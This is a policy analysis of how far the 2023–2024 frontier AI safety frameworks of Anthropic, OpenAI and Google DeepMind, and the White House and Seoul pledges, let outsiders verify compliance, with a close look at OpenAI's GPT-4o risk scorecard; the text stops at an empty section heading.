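# Transparency, Reporting and Outside Scrutiny in the 2023–2024 Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

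## The first three frameworks and what an outsider needs in order to check them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. These are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to build biological weapons, carrying out automated cyberattacks, or copying themselves from machine to machine. Between September 2023 and May 2024, three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each published a voluntary framework. Anthropic (2023), announcing the first, compared it to the testing that carmakers and aircraft makers do before a product goes on sale. But aircraft makers have to show their results to a regulator, and in 2023 no regulator had that job for AI models. Outsiders could check whether the companies followed their frameworks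 only by using what the companies chose to share.

The first framework was version 1.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic (2023) put the policy, which is about 22 pages long, into effect on September 19, 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on December 18 and has 27 pages, many of them tables and templates. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, was last with its seven-page *Frontier Safety Framework* (FSF), which Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) presented in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* on May 17, 2024. The FSF was also the most tentative of the three. The company called it exploratory and aimed to have it working by early 2025.

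### The rule they share

The first three frameworks use different terms for the same procedure. The developer tests the model, compares the result with a threshold it set in advance, and either applies the safeguards for that threshold or stops.

Anthropic built its framework on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale it adapted from the biosafety levels that govern laboratories handling dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate on its own. Anthropic promised to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures around it.

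OpenAI would rate each model low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Each category would get two ratings, one before safeguards and one after. OpenAI could release a model only if its ratings after safeguards were all medium or lower, and could develop it further only if they were all high or lower.

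DeepMind defined "Critical Capability Levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model approached one of these levels before the safeguards were ready, DeepMind would either pause further deployment or development, or add protocols such as more precise tests. Having the second option gives the company a lot of discretion.

A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. Nobody can measure that level directly, so developers use tests called evaluations as a proxy. For autonomy, Anthropic listed five placeholder tasks, each about two to eight hours' work for a human expert. One task was to add an administrator's page to an open-source web program. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered a warning. The score that triggers the warning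 is called the pass mark.

Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance. A model may score low because its safety training makes it refuse dangerous requests it has the knowledge to fulfil, or because it lacks the tools to complete a task it could otherwise manage. Anthropic therefore counted as ASL-3 any model that could reach the threshold after extra work costing less than 1% of its original training cost, and it allowed roughly $1,000 of computing per attempt at each autonomy task. An outsider needs to know how much effort the testers made before treating a low score as reassuring.

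### Publishing a rule, reporting on it, and letting others check

People use "transparency" for three different things here. A company can publish its rule, report what it did under the rule, or let someone else check whether the report is true. Each step goes further than the last, and the third gives readers a reason to believe the report. All three developers published a rule. Their commitments beyond that varied, and the wording sometimes suggested more than the clauses required.

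Anthropic's first RSP contains eight procedural commitments, which the company described as measures to ensure "verifiable compliance" with the rest of the policy. Two would give the public information. Anthropic would note changes in the document before making them and, where possible, share evaluation results after a model's release. The other six concern the company's internal operations or its business partners: contracts with distributors, internal safety drills, financial planning for a pause, test results for the board of directors, a staff member in charge of the policy who reports to the board each quarter, and a channel through which employees could report lapses. Outside audits appear only in the speculative pages about ASL-4, a level Anthropic had not yet defined.

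The people who could verify compliance were mostly insiders, namely the directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with the power to elect some of them. This internal check had some value because the quarterly report had to list deficiencies explicitly and the board could act on them, but it gave the public no way to verify compliance.

OpenAI set similar limits on who could see its records. Under the heading "internal visibility", it promised to open reports, decisions and audit trails to its board and, with redactions, to its staff. It went further than Anthropic in one respect, by promising to have independent third parties audit its evaluations.

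The companies had their own reasons to want outside scrutiny. In *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic wrote that it saw significant value in making its risk assessment "externally legible", and that it defined in advance which test results would be worrying so that production pressure would not weaken its standards. It also hoped there would be outside organizations able to judge the quality of its claims, and said it intended to add more independent checks to its 2023 arrangements over time.

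### Four things an outsider has to know

To tell whether a company kept a particular promise, an outsider needs four facts:

1. which rule was in force at the time;
2. whether the event that triggers the rule occurred;
3. what the company then did;
4. whether a breach would ever come to light.

A promise is checkable from outside when someone with only public information can tell whether the company kept it.

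Finding the rule in force is often harder than looking it up on a website. Companies revise these documents, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July of that year, was the ninth version. DeepMind published its framework months before it expected to implement it, so a reader in the summer of 2024 could not tell which parts were already binding. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised the same difficulty about OpenAI's Beta framework. OpenAI said it was adopting the framework, but every evaluation in it was illustrative and the company had not yet launched the scorecard of ratings.

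Readers can disagree about what a framework requires even when its text is final. The second version of Anthropic's framework, published in October 2024, provided for "routine" checks on whether six months had passed since the last full evaluation. In *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one writer complained that this fell short of a promise to evaluate at least every six months. A respondent who referred to Anthropic as "we" replied that the text made exactly that promise.

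The trigger is usually the hardest fact for outsiders to learn, because it tends to occur during a training run or within a testing team. The company's response is sometimes easier to check. If a Claude model had hit a pass mark under RSP 1.0 and Anthropic had concluded that the test was overcautious, it would have had to write new tests and update the policy before it continued training. Anyone could have read that update, whereas a pause in training produces no similar public record. In DeepMind's case, even reliable news that training had continued would be little evidence of a breach, since the framework allowed extra protocols in place of a pause.

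Outsiders can learn the rule, the trigger and the response from an honest company's report. But to learn of a breach when the report is wrong or never appears, they depend on an auditor, a government with access, an employee who speaks up, or a duty on the company to disclose its own lapses.

### A worked example: when is a test due?

RSP 1.0 required Anthropic to evaluate its models for the next level's dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", including during training. It also required evaluations every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

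Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. On its own it understates progress, because developers keep finding methods that get more out of each calculation. Effective compute corrects for this by estimating how much compute the same model would have needed without those improvements. If a company doubles its calculations and finds a technique that makes each one twice as productive, its effective compute quadruples, which is enough to require a test.

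Anthropic proposed to track effective compute through model performance, for instance cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls fairly regularly as compute grows, so a company that has plotted this curve for its older methods can find how much compute those methods would need to match a new model's loss. That amount is the new model's effective compute, and the trigger is an effective compute at least four times that of the last model tested.

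Anthropic combined its fourfold testing interval with a safety margin, aiming to set its test thresholds so that a model would reach them while still a factor of six, in effective compute, short of the real danger. A model that narrowly missed a threshold could grow fourfold before its next test and still be a factor of 1.5 (6/4) short of danger, so training could continue while the evaluators worked. OpenAI set a lower trigger for testing, any rise of more than twofold, and added major algorithmic breakthroughs, but it fixed no calendar interval. DeepMind was "aiming" to test at every sixfold rise and every three months, with thresholds designed to be reached at least sixfold short of danger, so a model could in principle use up the whole margin between two rounds of tests.

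Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. According to the *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the model improved on the company's previous best, Claude 3 Opus, but did not trigger the fourfold threshold.

The rule in force was public. Version 1.0 was online, and the Anthropic list of versions shows nothing replacing it until October 15, 2024. The text left open which model the fourfold rise was to count from, but Anthropic had cleared that up in its May reflections: the most recently tested one, which here meant Claude 3 Opus. (It wrote plain "compute" there, without the "effective".)

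The addendum said the trigger had not been met, but readers could not check this because Anthropic did not give either model's effective compute, the ratio between the two, or the curve behind it. They could see that the share of problems solved on an internal coding test had risen from 38% to 64%, and that accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions had risen from 50.4% to 59.4%. Those are large gains, but they don't show whether effective compute had risen fourfold. Anthropic's definition counts better fine-tuning towards that rise, yet cross-entropy loss, the measure it offered as an example, may barely register fine-tuning. The answer could therefore depend on which measure the company used, and the addendum does not say. Readers could not check the three-month rule either, because Anthropic gave no dates for the previous round of tests or for this one.

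Anthropic tested the model anyway, for CBRN, cyber and autonomous capabilities, and classed it as ASL-2. It described the types of test and reported that the model had exceeded none of the limits it had set beforehand, but it did not publish those limits or the model's scores. It also named two outside testers: the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals that had advised Anthropic on the policy itself. The addendum contains no findings from either.

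If the true ratio had been five and Anthropic had skipped the tests, no public document would have shown the breach. The officer in charge of the policy would have had to report it to the board, but no clause required anyone to share that report further. Anthropic did later volunteer that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, which outsiders could not have discovered because they did not have the dates.

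None of this suggests that Anthropic misjudged the ratio. The missing number mattered little this time, because Anthropic ran tests even though it read the policy as not requiring them. It would have mattered more if a developer under pressure to release had taken "not triggered" as permission to skip the tests.

The gap also did not have to be so wide. Anthropic had pledged to restrict knowledge of its training techniques before it trained ASL-3 models, to avoid spreading dangerous models, and a full account of its methods would have been hard to reconcile with that pledge. Publishing a single ratio would have revealed far less, and an auditor bound to confidentiality could have examined the curve itself.

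### What each company promised to show

The table below marks an entry "promised" only where the company committed to informing outsiders or giving them access. Some entries are close calls. OpenAI never explicitly said it would publish its scorecard, but it made the scorecard one of three sections of a public document, and the template shows test results under each rating. Anthropic stated Claude 2's level in RSP 1.0 but did not promise to do the same for later models. It also anticipated contacting the authorities over serious misuse and consulting them before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency, but it did not promise them test results or access to models. Its reports of lapses went to the board, so that entry reads "absent".

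METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) describes the accountability clauses of all three companies as "exploratory intentions". That is accurate for DeepMind, which was exploring whether to alert outside bodies and how to involve third parties. But it understates OpenAI's commitment, which was that third parties "will" audit its evaluations. It also understates Anthropic's October 2024 revision, for which the entries on outside checks, governments and noncompliance would all be "promised".

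| Kind of promise | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 (September 2023) | OpenAI, Beta (December 2023) | Google DeepMind, FSF 1.0 (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ratings of models | Absent | Promised | Absent |
| Evaluation results | Promised | Promised | Absent |
| Changes to the framework | Promised | Absent | Promised |
| Outside checks | To be explored | Promised | To be explored |
| Notice or access for governments | Absent | Promised | To be explored |
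| The company's own noncompliance | Absent | Absent | Absent |

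## What companies pledged to disclose at the White House and in Seoul

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also made promises to governments about disclosure. They signed a set of voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first framework. They signed a second set at the AI Seoul Summit on May 21, 2024, four days after DeepMind published its framework. Neither set carries penalties. The pledges are a baseline because they apply to each company regardless of what its framework says. A company whose framework doesn't promise to publish test results may still have pledged to do so.

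### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Commitments 1, 2 and 6 concern disclosure.

Under commitment 6, companies publish a report for every significant new public release within scope. The report should include the company's safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities, "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". It should also cover limitations that affect the model's suitable uses, effects on societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's fitness for release. The exception for irresponsible disclosure applies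 only to the safety evaluations, not to the adversarial testing. The commitment sets no deadline, so a company could publish its report months after the release. It also requires no report for a model that a company uses only internally.

Commitment 6 is easier to check than a rule that depends on effective compute, because outsiders can see a release and look for the report. They might not notice a missing test, though. If a report contains nothing on self-replication, the company may have judged the results too dangerous to publish, or it may never have run the test.

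Commitment 1 would help with this if companies followed it fully. In it, companies promised internal and external red-teaming (having people probe a model for harmful behaviour) for all major releases within scope, with attention to weapons, cyberattacks and self-replication where relevant. They also promised to disclose their "red-teaming and safety procedures" in the same public reports. Readers could then learn which dangers a company had tested for, even if it withheld the results.

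*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the signatories on their public record. It treats commitment 6 as the only one that promised public information, which overlooks the line about procedures in commitment 1. But it correctly notes that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

Commitment 2 is weaker than its title, which is to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on matters including dangerous capabilities. The companies committed to establish or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, and all three belong to one, the Frontier Model Forum. Such a forum "can" help them share information about new capabilities and threats, and they would engage with governments "as appropriate". This wording would make it hard to accuse a member of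 a breach even if it never showed a government any test results.

### Which releases the White House pledges covered

Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier, plus DALL-E 2 for images. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out within days that this limit excluded any model no more capable than GPT-4. The wording also seemed to exclude narrower systems, so a model built only for biology might need no report, however dangerous it was.

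The word "current" could refer to July 2023 or to the time of each new model's release. Under the first reading, the commitments cover every later model stronger than GPT-4, which would soon include most major releases. Under the second, they cover only models stronger than everything on the market at the time, so a company in second place would owe no report even on the strongest model it had ever built. The White House did not say which meaning it intended or how to measure "overall more powerful".

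In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Their text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), differs from the July version in scope. It covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment". This was probably a sensible change, since few of the new signatories were likely to overtake GPT-4 and the July wording would have required little of them.

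The September wording covers a company's best model yet, even when a rival has a better one. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models that are weaker than the company's own flagship, including ones much more capable than GPT-4. Because it compares a new release with the most advanced model the company has "produced", a company that had built a very strong model and kept it in-house could release its second-best model without a report.

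Whether the pledges covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the June 2024 model discussed in the previous section, depends on their wording. It improved on Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's previous best, so the September clause covered it unless Anthropic had a stronger model in-house. The July clause clearly covered it if "frontier" means the frontier as it stood in 2023. If the frontier advances as new models are released, someone would first have to show that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better overall than every competitor's model.

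It is also unclear whether the September clause ever applied to Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The White House issued the September text for the second group of signatories, and it contains no statement that the first seven had accepted the change, although Wang and colleagues describe the clause as a modification of the commitments' scope. It is safer to assume that the July clause still governed all three.

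### The Seoul commitments

The UK and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day of the Seoul summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories: the seven companies that signed at the White House in July 2023, plus Cohere, G42, IBM, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai.

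The signatories pledged to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, due in France in early 2025. Anyone can check whether a company complied by looking for the document. The pledge required little of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, which already had frameworks, but more of the others. By November 2025 the list had grown to twenty companies, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight had still not published a framework.

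The policy archive AGORA reproduces the full text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which has eight numbered commitments. In the first five, companies promise to assess risks, set thresholds for intolerable ones, explain their safeguards, decide in advance what to do if a model crosses a threshold, and keep improving at all of this. In the sixth, they promise to adhere to the first five and to assign people and resources to doing so. The last two, VII and VIII, cover what companies tell outsiders.

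Under Commitment VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they implement the first six commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They "should still" share fuller details with trusted actors, "as appropriate", including the government of the country where they have their headquarters. For Google, that is the United States government, although DeepMind is based in London.

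Commitment VII covers more than the White House reports in some ways. It applies whether or not a model is publicly released, and the risk assessments it covers include, "as appropriate", those before and during training. The Seoul definition of frontier AI also includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model that only equals the most advanced counts. But commitment VII is much less specific about what to publish. A company could describe its testing process at length without giving any results, and a critic would struggle to show that it had broken the commitment.

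Commitment VII may oblige companies to disclose some of their own failures. It covers implementation of commitment VI, the promise to adhere to the first five, so an account that left out a known failure to adhere would be incomplete. But those five commitments are broad, and a company may break its own rules, which are often stricter, without breaching them. For example, when Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days late, it missed its own deadline, which has no counterpart in the Seoul text.

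Companies also pledged to be open about changes to their approach, "including their reasons, through public updates". The pledge covers the approach itself, so a company that changed its practice would need to publish an update even if its framework's wording stayed the same. Companies do not have to announce a change before making it.

### Can a company answer "none"?

Under commitment VIII, companies explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it. This wording leaves open whether a company could keep the commitment by publishing a single sentence saying that no outsiders take part.

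A company that truthfully says it involves no outsiders meets the Seoul commitment as worded. The commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved, and those words would be pointless if "not at all" were an unacceptable answer. Although answering "none" explains very little, it is also consistent with the commitment's heading, about being "appropriately transparent to external actors". The heading concerns what outsiders can know about the company, and the answer tells them that nobody independent is checking.

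Signatories also affirmed that they would implement current best practices, including external red-teaming, so a company with no outsiders in its risk assessment would be admitting that it fell short. A company's thresholds should also have had input from trusted actors. But the commitments have no similar provision for outside involvement in checking whether a company follows its own rules. A company could hire outside red-teamers, consult its government about thresholds, and let nobody check its adherence, and it would still keep every one of the Seoul commitments if it said so openly.

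Commitment VIII still has some value, because a company that stays silent breaks it. Readers can check a company's publications to see whether it has addressed risks, adequacy and adherence. If it claims outside help it never had, the supposed helpers can contradict it. Some companies have since gone beyond explanation and committed to commission outside reviews of their compliance. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) gives Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, as its leading examples.

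### How the first three frameworks compare

The table compares the frameworks with the pledges. All three companies published their frameworks before they signed the Seoul commitments, so any shortfall against those commitments was not yet a breach, and the company still had time to fix it.

| Pledge | Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | OpenAI, Beta | Google DeepMind, FSF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House 6: report evaluations at release | Further on scope, looser on exceptions | Further: risk ratings as well as results | Short: no promise of results |
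| White House 2 and Seoul VII: share information with governments | Short: no promise of results or access | Further: access promised | Short: still exploring whether to alert outside bodies |
| Seoul: explain changes publicly | Further on timing, short on reasons | Short: no promise | Notice of changes promised |
| Seoul VII: public account of implementation | Short: compliance reports go to the board | Short: records open to board and staff | Short: no promise |
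| Seoul VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Partial: audits discussed only for ASL-4 | Further on risks (audits of evaluations), silent on adherence | Partial: still exploring how to involve third parties |

Anthropic's promise to share evaluation results was not limited to models beyond the industry frontier, so it could apply to a release that the White House pledge left out. Its condition, "where possible", is looser than the White House one. Under commitment 6, a company can withhold a result only if it believes publishing it would be irresponsible, whereas "where possible" could also allow it to withhold a result for commercial reasons or lack of time.

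OpenAI went furthest beyond the White House and Seoul commitments. Its Beta framework included rating a model's danger on a fixed scale and having third parties audit the tests, neither of which those commitments required. However, it made no promise to the public about changes to the framework. After May 2024, the Seoul pledge required OpenAI to give the public reasons for any change in its approach.

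The baseline matters most for DeepMind, because the FSF does not promise to publish evaluation results. Google had promised to do so ten months earlier, in July 2023, for models within the White House scope. A critic who wanted to hold DeepMind to a published commitment to release results would have had to cite the July 2023 text and then argue that the model in question was beyond the frontier.

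None of the three frameworks adequately provides for a public account of whether the company followed its own rules. Anthropic partly closed this gap with its October 2024 revision, before the French summit. DeepMind issued a second version in February 2025, the month of the summit. OpenAI did not replace its Beta version until April, after the deadline had passed.

### Later pledges

The nearest successor to the Seoul commitments is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on November 9, 2026 at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. It names the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that OpenAI and Anthropic signed and Google did not, so the Call covers only two of the three companies.

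Two government versions of the Paris declaration differ in their signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies, and notes that the declaration remains open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Only the Dutch version includes "verification" among the areas where signatories want immediate results.

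Developers who signed in Paris commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. This pledge resembles commitment 6 but is not limited to models that beat the industry frontier. It does not require a report for each release or specify whether developers must disclose to the public or to governments. The signatories jointly agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make results easier to compare across companies. They set no publication date and no criteria for what counts as sensitive.

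The Paris text is stronger than commitment VIII on outside scrutiny in one respect, because developers agree to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators and could no longer comfortably answer "none". Its qualifications weaken this commitment considerably. Developers must give support only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and as is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could take as permission to carry on as before. They do not promise to tell anyone whether they have followed their own frameworks.

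All three companies signed a White House accord in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes provisions for independent audits and for a board-level committee to review internal progress reports, but no enforcement mechanism. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, the companies have until December 31, 2026 to arrange outside evaluation and until January 31, 2027 to set up independent committees to review compliance. Outsiders can check whether the companies meet those deadlines, but a company could meet both without publishing what the evaluators or the committee found.

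## OpenAI's risk scorecard

OpenAI's scorecard was meant to summarize how dangerous each model was, which neither the White House pledge nor the Seoul pledge required. OpenAI introduced the scorecard in December 2023, first published a model's ratings by category in August 2024, and retired the scorecard in April 2025.

### How the scorecard worked

The scorecard template in OpenAI's Beta framework is a table with a row for each of the four categories it tracked and a fifth for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that nobody had yet identified. OpenAI defined the four risk levels separately for each tracked category. In cybersecurity, for example, a medium-risk model makes attackers much faster at key tasks (OpenAI suggested more than twice as fast), while a high-risk model can develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help. OpenAI did not define the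 levels for the fifth row, so it is hard to say what a "low" rating there would mean.

To rate a model's risk before safeguards, OpenAI would test it without them, using tailored prompts and versions fine-tuned for the misuse in question, to find out the worst the model could do. For the rating after safeguards, it would run the same tests with the safeguards in place, such as training to refuse dangerous requests.

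OpenAI based its limits on release and further development on a model's rating after safeguards, and its security requirements on the rating before safeguards. If a model reached high without safeguards, OpenAI had to protect it against theft, since a thief could get around the company's safeguards. In one of the framework's examples, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. OpenAI holds the model back until safeguards bring its rating down to medium, and hardens security against the people most likely to want it, such as foreign disinformation groups. No decision in the framework depended on whether a rating was low or medium.

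The Preparedness team would run the tests and keep the scorecard up to date. It had four members on launch day, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), and hoped to grow to 15 to 20. Each month it would report to the company's leaders, the board and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company that weighed the evidence. The leaders decided whether to change a rating, and the board could reverse their decision.

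### Did OpenAI promise to publish it?

OpenAI wrote that in the framework's scorecard section it "will indicate our current assessments" of the risk in each category. It gave no date for the first assessments and did not say where later ones would appear.

This reads most naturally as a promise to the public, since the scorecard was a section of a public document. OpenAI also left the details of its evaluations to that section.

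Other parts of the framework make the scorecard look more like an internal tool. OpenAI described it as a way to track risk, put its own staff in charge of it, and sent proposed changes through an internal process. The "internal visibility" clause gives only the board and staff access to reports and decisions. But the same clause covers the framework, which OpenAI had just published, so it makes more sense as a minimum for what insiders could see than as a limit on what outsiders could see.

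OpenAI's launch post doesn't make clear whether the company would publish its risk ratings. In the post, which the blogger thezvi quoted at length in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said it would produce "scorecards" and detailed reports, and said separately that it planned "to share updates externally". A plan to share updates is weaker than a promise to publish ratings, and thezvi remarked that a commitment to publish the reports would have been even better. Axios's launch-day story explained the rating system and reported that the board would learn the findings, but mentioned no plan to tell the public.

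Later statements are mixed on whether the scorecard was meant for the public. *GPT‑4o mini* (2024), OpenAI's July 2024 announcement of a smaller model, referred to a "forthcoming GPT-4o system card and Preparedness scorecard" in which the company planned to share details of risks that outside experts had helped identify. OpenAI clearly expected people to read the scorecard. Seven months later, ahead of the Paris summit, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* described the scorecard as a way to check, before a release, that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. Under transparency, it listed system cards but not the scorecard.

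On balance, OpenAI did promise to publish its ratings, but it never said when. That makes a breach hard to prove, because the company could always say the ratings were still coming. The closest it came to setting a deadline was saying that the scorecard would be "dynamic (i.e., frequently updated)", and a scorecard that stayed empty for months fell short of that.

OpenAI never filled in the scorecard section of the framework itself. It made no changes to the document until April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, so the section held only the template while the Beta was in force. When the company published ratings, it put them in system cards.

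OpenAI had planned to revise the scorecard as it observed misuse and as new research came in, so that people could see the current rating of a model already on sale. But a system card normally records OpenAI's assessment of a model at the time of writing.

### GPT-4o's missing scorecard

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, almost five months after it adopted the framework. It published no scorecard, but wrote in the launch announcement that it had tested the model in all four tracked categories, with and without safeguards, and that GPT-4o did not score "above Medium risk" in any of them.

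In the announcement, OpenAI said the model was within the release limit but did not give its ratings. Each of the four categories could be low or medium, so the statement was consistent with sixteen combinations, and OpenAI gave no test results that might have narrowed them down.

In late July, OpenAI added a "Risk Scorecard" passage near the bottom of its GPT-4o page. OpenAI rated the model medium overall, both before and after safeguards, and explained that the overall rating is the highest rating in any category. Readers could therefore tell only that at least one of the four categories was rated medium and none was rated higher. The passage is dated May 8, five days before the launch, but it is missing from an archived copy of the page from July 24 and appears in one from July 26.

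OpenAI published the ratings for each category on August 8, 87 days after the launch, in its *GPT-4o system card*. It rated cybersecurity, biological threats and model autonomy low, and persuasion medium. On the accompanying web page, *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI described persuasion as "borderline medium" and said that it was publishing the card together with the scorecard.

Part of the delay had a reasonable explanation. Much of the card concerns GPT-4o's voice features, which OpenAI released after the text version, and outside red-teamers worked on the model until late June. But OpenAI could have published the text ratings in May, when it already knew them well enough to announce that none was above medium. The model's only medium rating came from its text abilities, and its voice was rated low.

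The published scorecard also covered fewer risks than the template. It had no row for unknown unknowns, and it had "biological threats" in place of the template's CBRN category. Readers therefore got no rating for chemical, radiological or nuclear risks, even though OpenAI listed all of CBRN among the categories its evaluations covered.

Each category has only one rating, which the Safety Advisory Group recommended for the model before safeguards. The card omits the ratings after safeguards, but a careful reader could infer them from the July passage, which put the overall rating after safeguards at medium. Safeguards should not make a model more dangerous, so the three categories rated low must have stayed low, and the medium rating must have been for persuasion. This suggests that the safeguards had not lowered the persuasion rating, which the framework permitted.

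OpenAI's record improved after this. It issued a system card for its reasoning model o1 in December 2024 and one for Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, in January 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed these and four others, including GPT-4o, as releases for which the company had published its findings. It committed to keep publishing them "with each frontier model release, just as we've done" for those six, though this wording overstates what OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

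### What one rating tells a reader

OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion. Under the Beta's definitions, a model rated low is about as persuasive as a low-quality article. One rated medium is comparable to typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper, and one rated high matches "a country-wide change agent", which OpenAI explained as something that could dramatically affect elections. A reader could therefore learn from this one entry in the table that GPT-4o could write about as persuasively as an ordinary columnist and that OpenAI did not consider it a threat to national elections.

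A rating on the scorecard does not show how OpenAI reached it. OpenAI's template lists evidence beneath each rating. For persuasion, one line compares how far the model's writing and human writing shift people's beliefs, given as "X% vs Y%". Because X and Y are placeholders, nobody outside the company knew what score would earn a model a medium rating.

In the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI wrote that it had used "pre-registered thresholds", meaning ones fixed before the test, but it did not publish them. To test persuasion, it compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI was no more persuasive overall, though it did better in three cases out of twelve. OpenAI concluded that the model "marginally" crossed into medium risk.

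Without the threshold, a reader can't tell why three wins out of twelve earned a "medium". If the pass mark was three wins, GPT-4o only just reached it, which would fit the word "marginally". But the published definition of medium requires *comparable* persuasiveness, so a model that tied with professional writers in all twelve cases would meet it without any wins. OpenAI may have used a stricter test for medium than the one it published, in which case some models that deserved a medium would have been rated low.

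Confusing a low rating with a medium one would have had no practical consequences, since OpenAI could release models with either rating on the same terms. The dangerous mistake would be to rate a model medium when it should have been rated high. To prove that OpenAI had made this mistake on persuasion, a critic would have to show that GPT-4o was as effective as a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI never said what result would show that. It is unclear, for example, whether beating professional writers in all twelve cases would have earned the model a high rating or a medium one.

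thezvi had complained about this when the framework came out, calling the persuasion levels far too vague and asking for a numerical score. The same post contains guesses about GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model: medium for cybersecurity and low for persuasion. OpenAI later rated GPT-4o the other way round in both categories, although it described the new model as only matching GPT-4 Turbo, a version of GPT-4, on English text and code. These were guesses by someone who had run no tests, so they are little evidence of a mistake by OpenAI. They do show how differently two readers could apply the same definitions.

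An outsider would have had a better chance of disproving a rating in cybersecurity. If someone had got the public version of GPT-4o to develop a valuable exploit against a well-defended system on its own, that would have shown that the model belonged at high. In model autonomy, the definition of high involves research tasks on a "production" machine-learning codebase, and OpenAI's example was a change to its own code, which outsiders could only imitate. In biology, the proof would be a novice making a weapon with the model's help, which nobody should attempt. In every category, outsiders had only the released model with its safeguards, whereas OpenAI's ratings were for the model without them, so a failure to get dangerous help from GPT-4o might only have meant that the safeguards were working.

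Two of the low ratings are open to question on OpenAI's own evidence. OpenAI defines medium risk in cybersecurity by how much faster the model makes human attackers. But the test it reported for its cybersecurity rating had GPT-4o attempt hacking competitions by itself, and a model could do badly at those and still double a professional's speed. The template includes a test of people working with the model's help, but the card gives no such result for cybersecurity.

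The biology rating raises a similar problem. A model rated low is, by definition, about as useful as textbooks and search engines. Yet the forum post *GPT-4o system card*, which shares the card's title, pointed out that OpenAI's graph showed a clear boost for people who used GPT-4o on tasks relevant to creating a biological threat. OpenAI said the model's help was not "sufficient to meet our medium risk threshold". That may well be right, since a medium rating requires "meaningfully improved" assistance for experts. But OpenAI did not say how much improvement is meaningful, so readers could not check.

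### How version 2 replaced the scorecard

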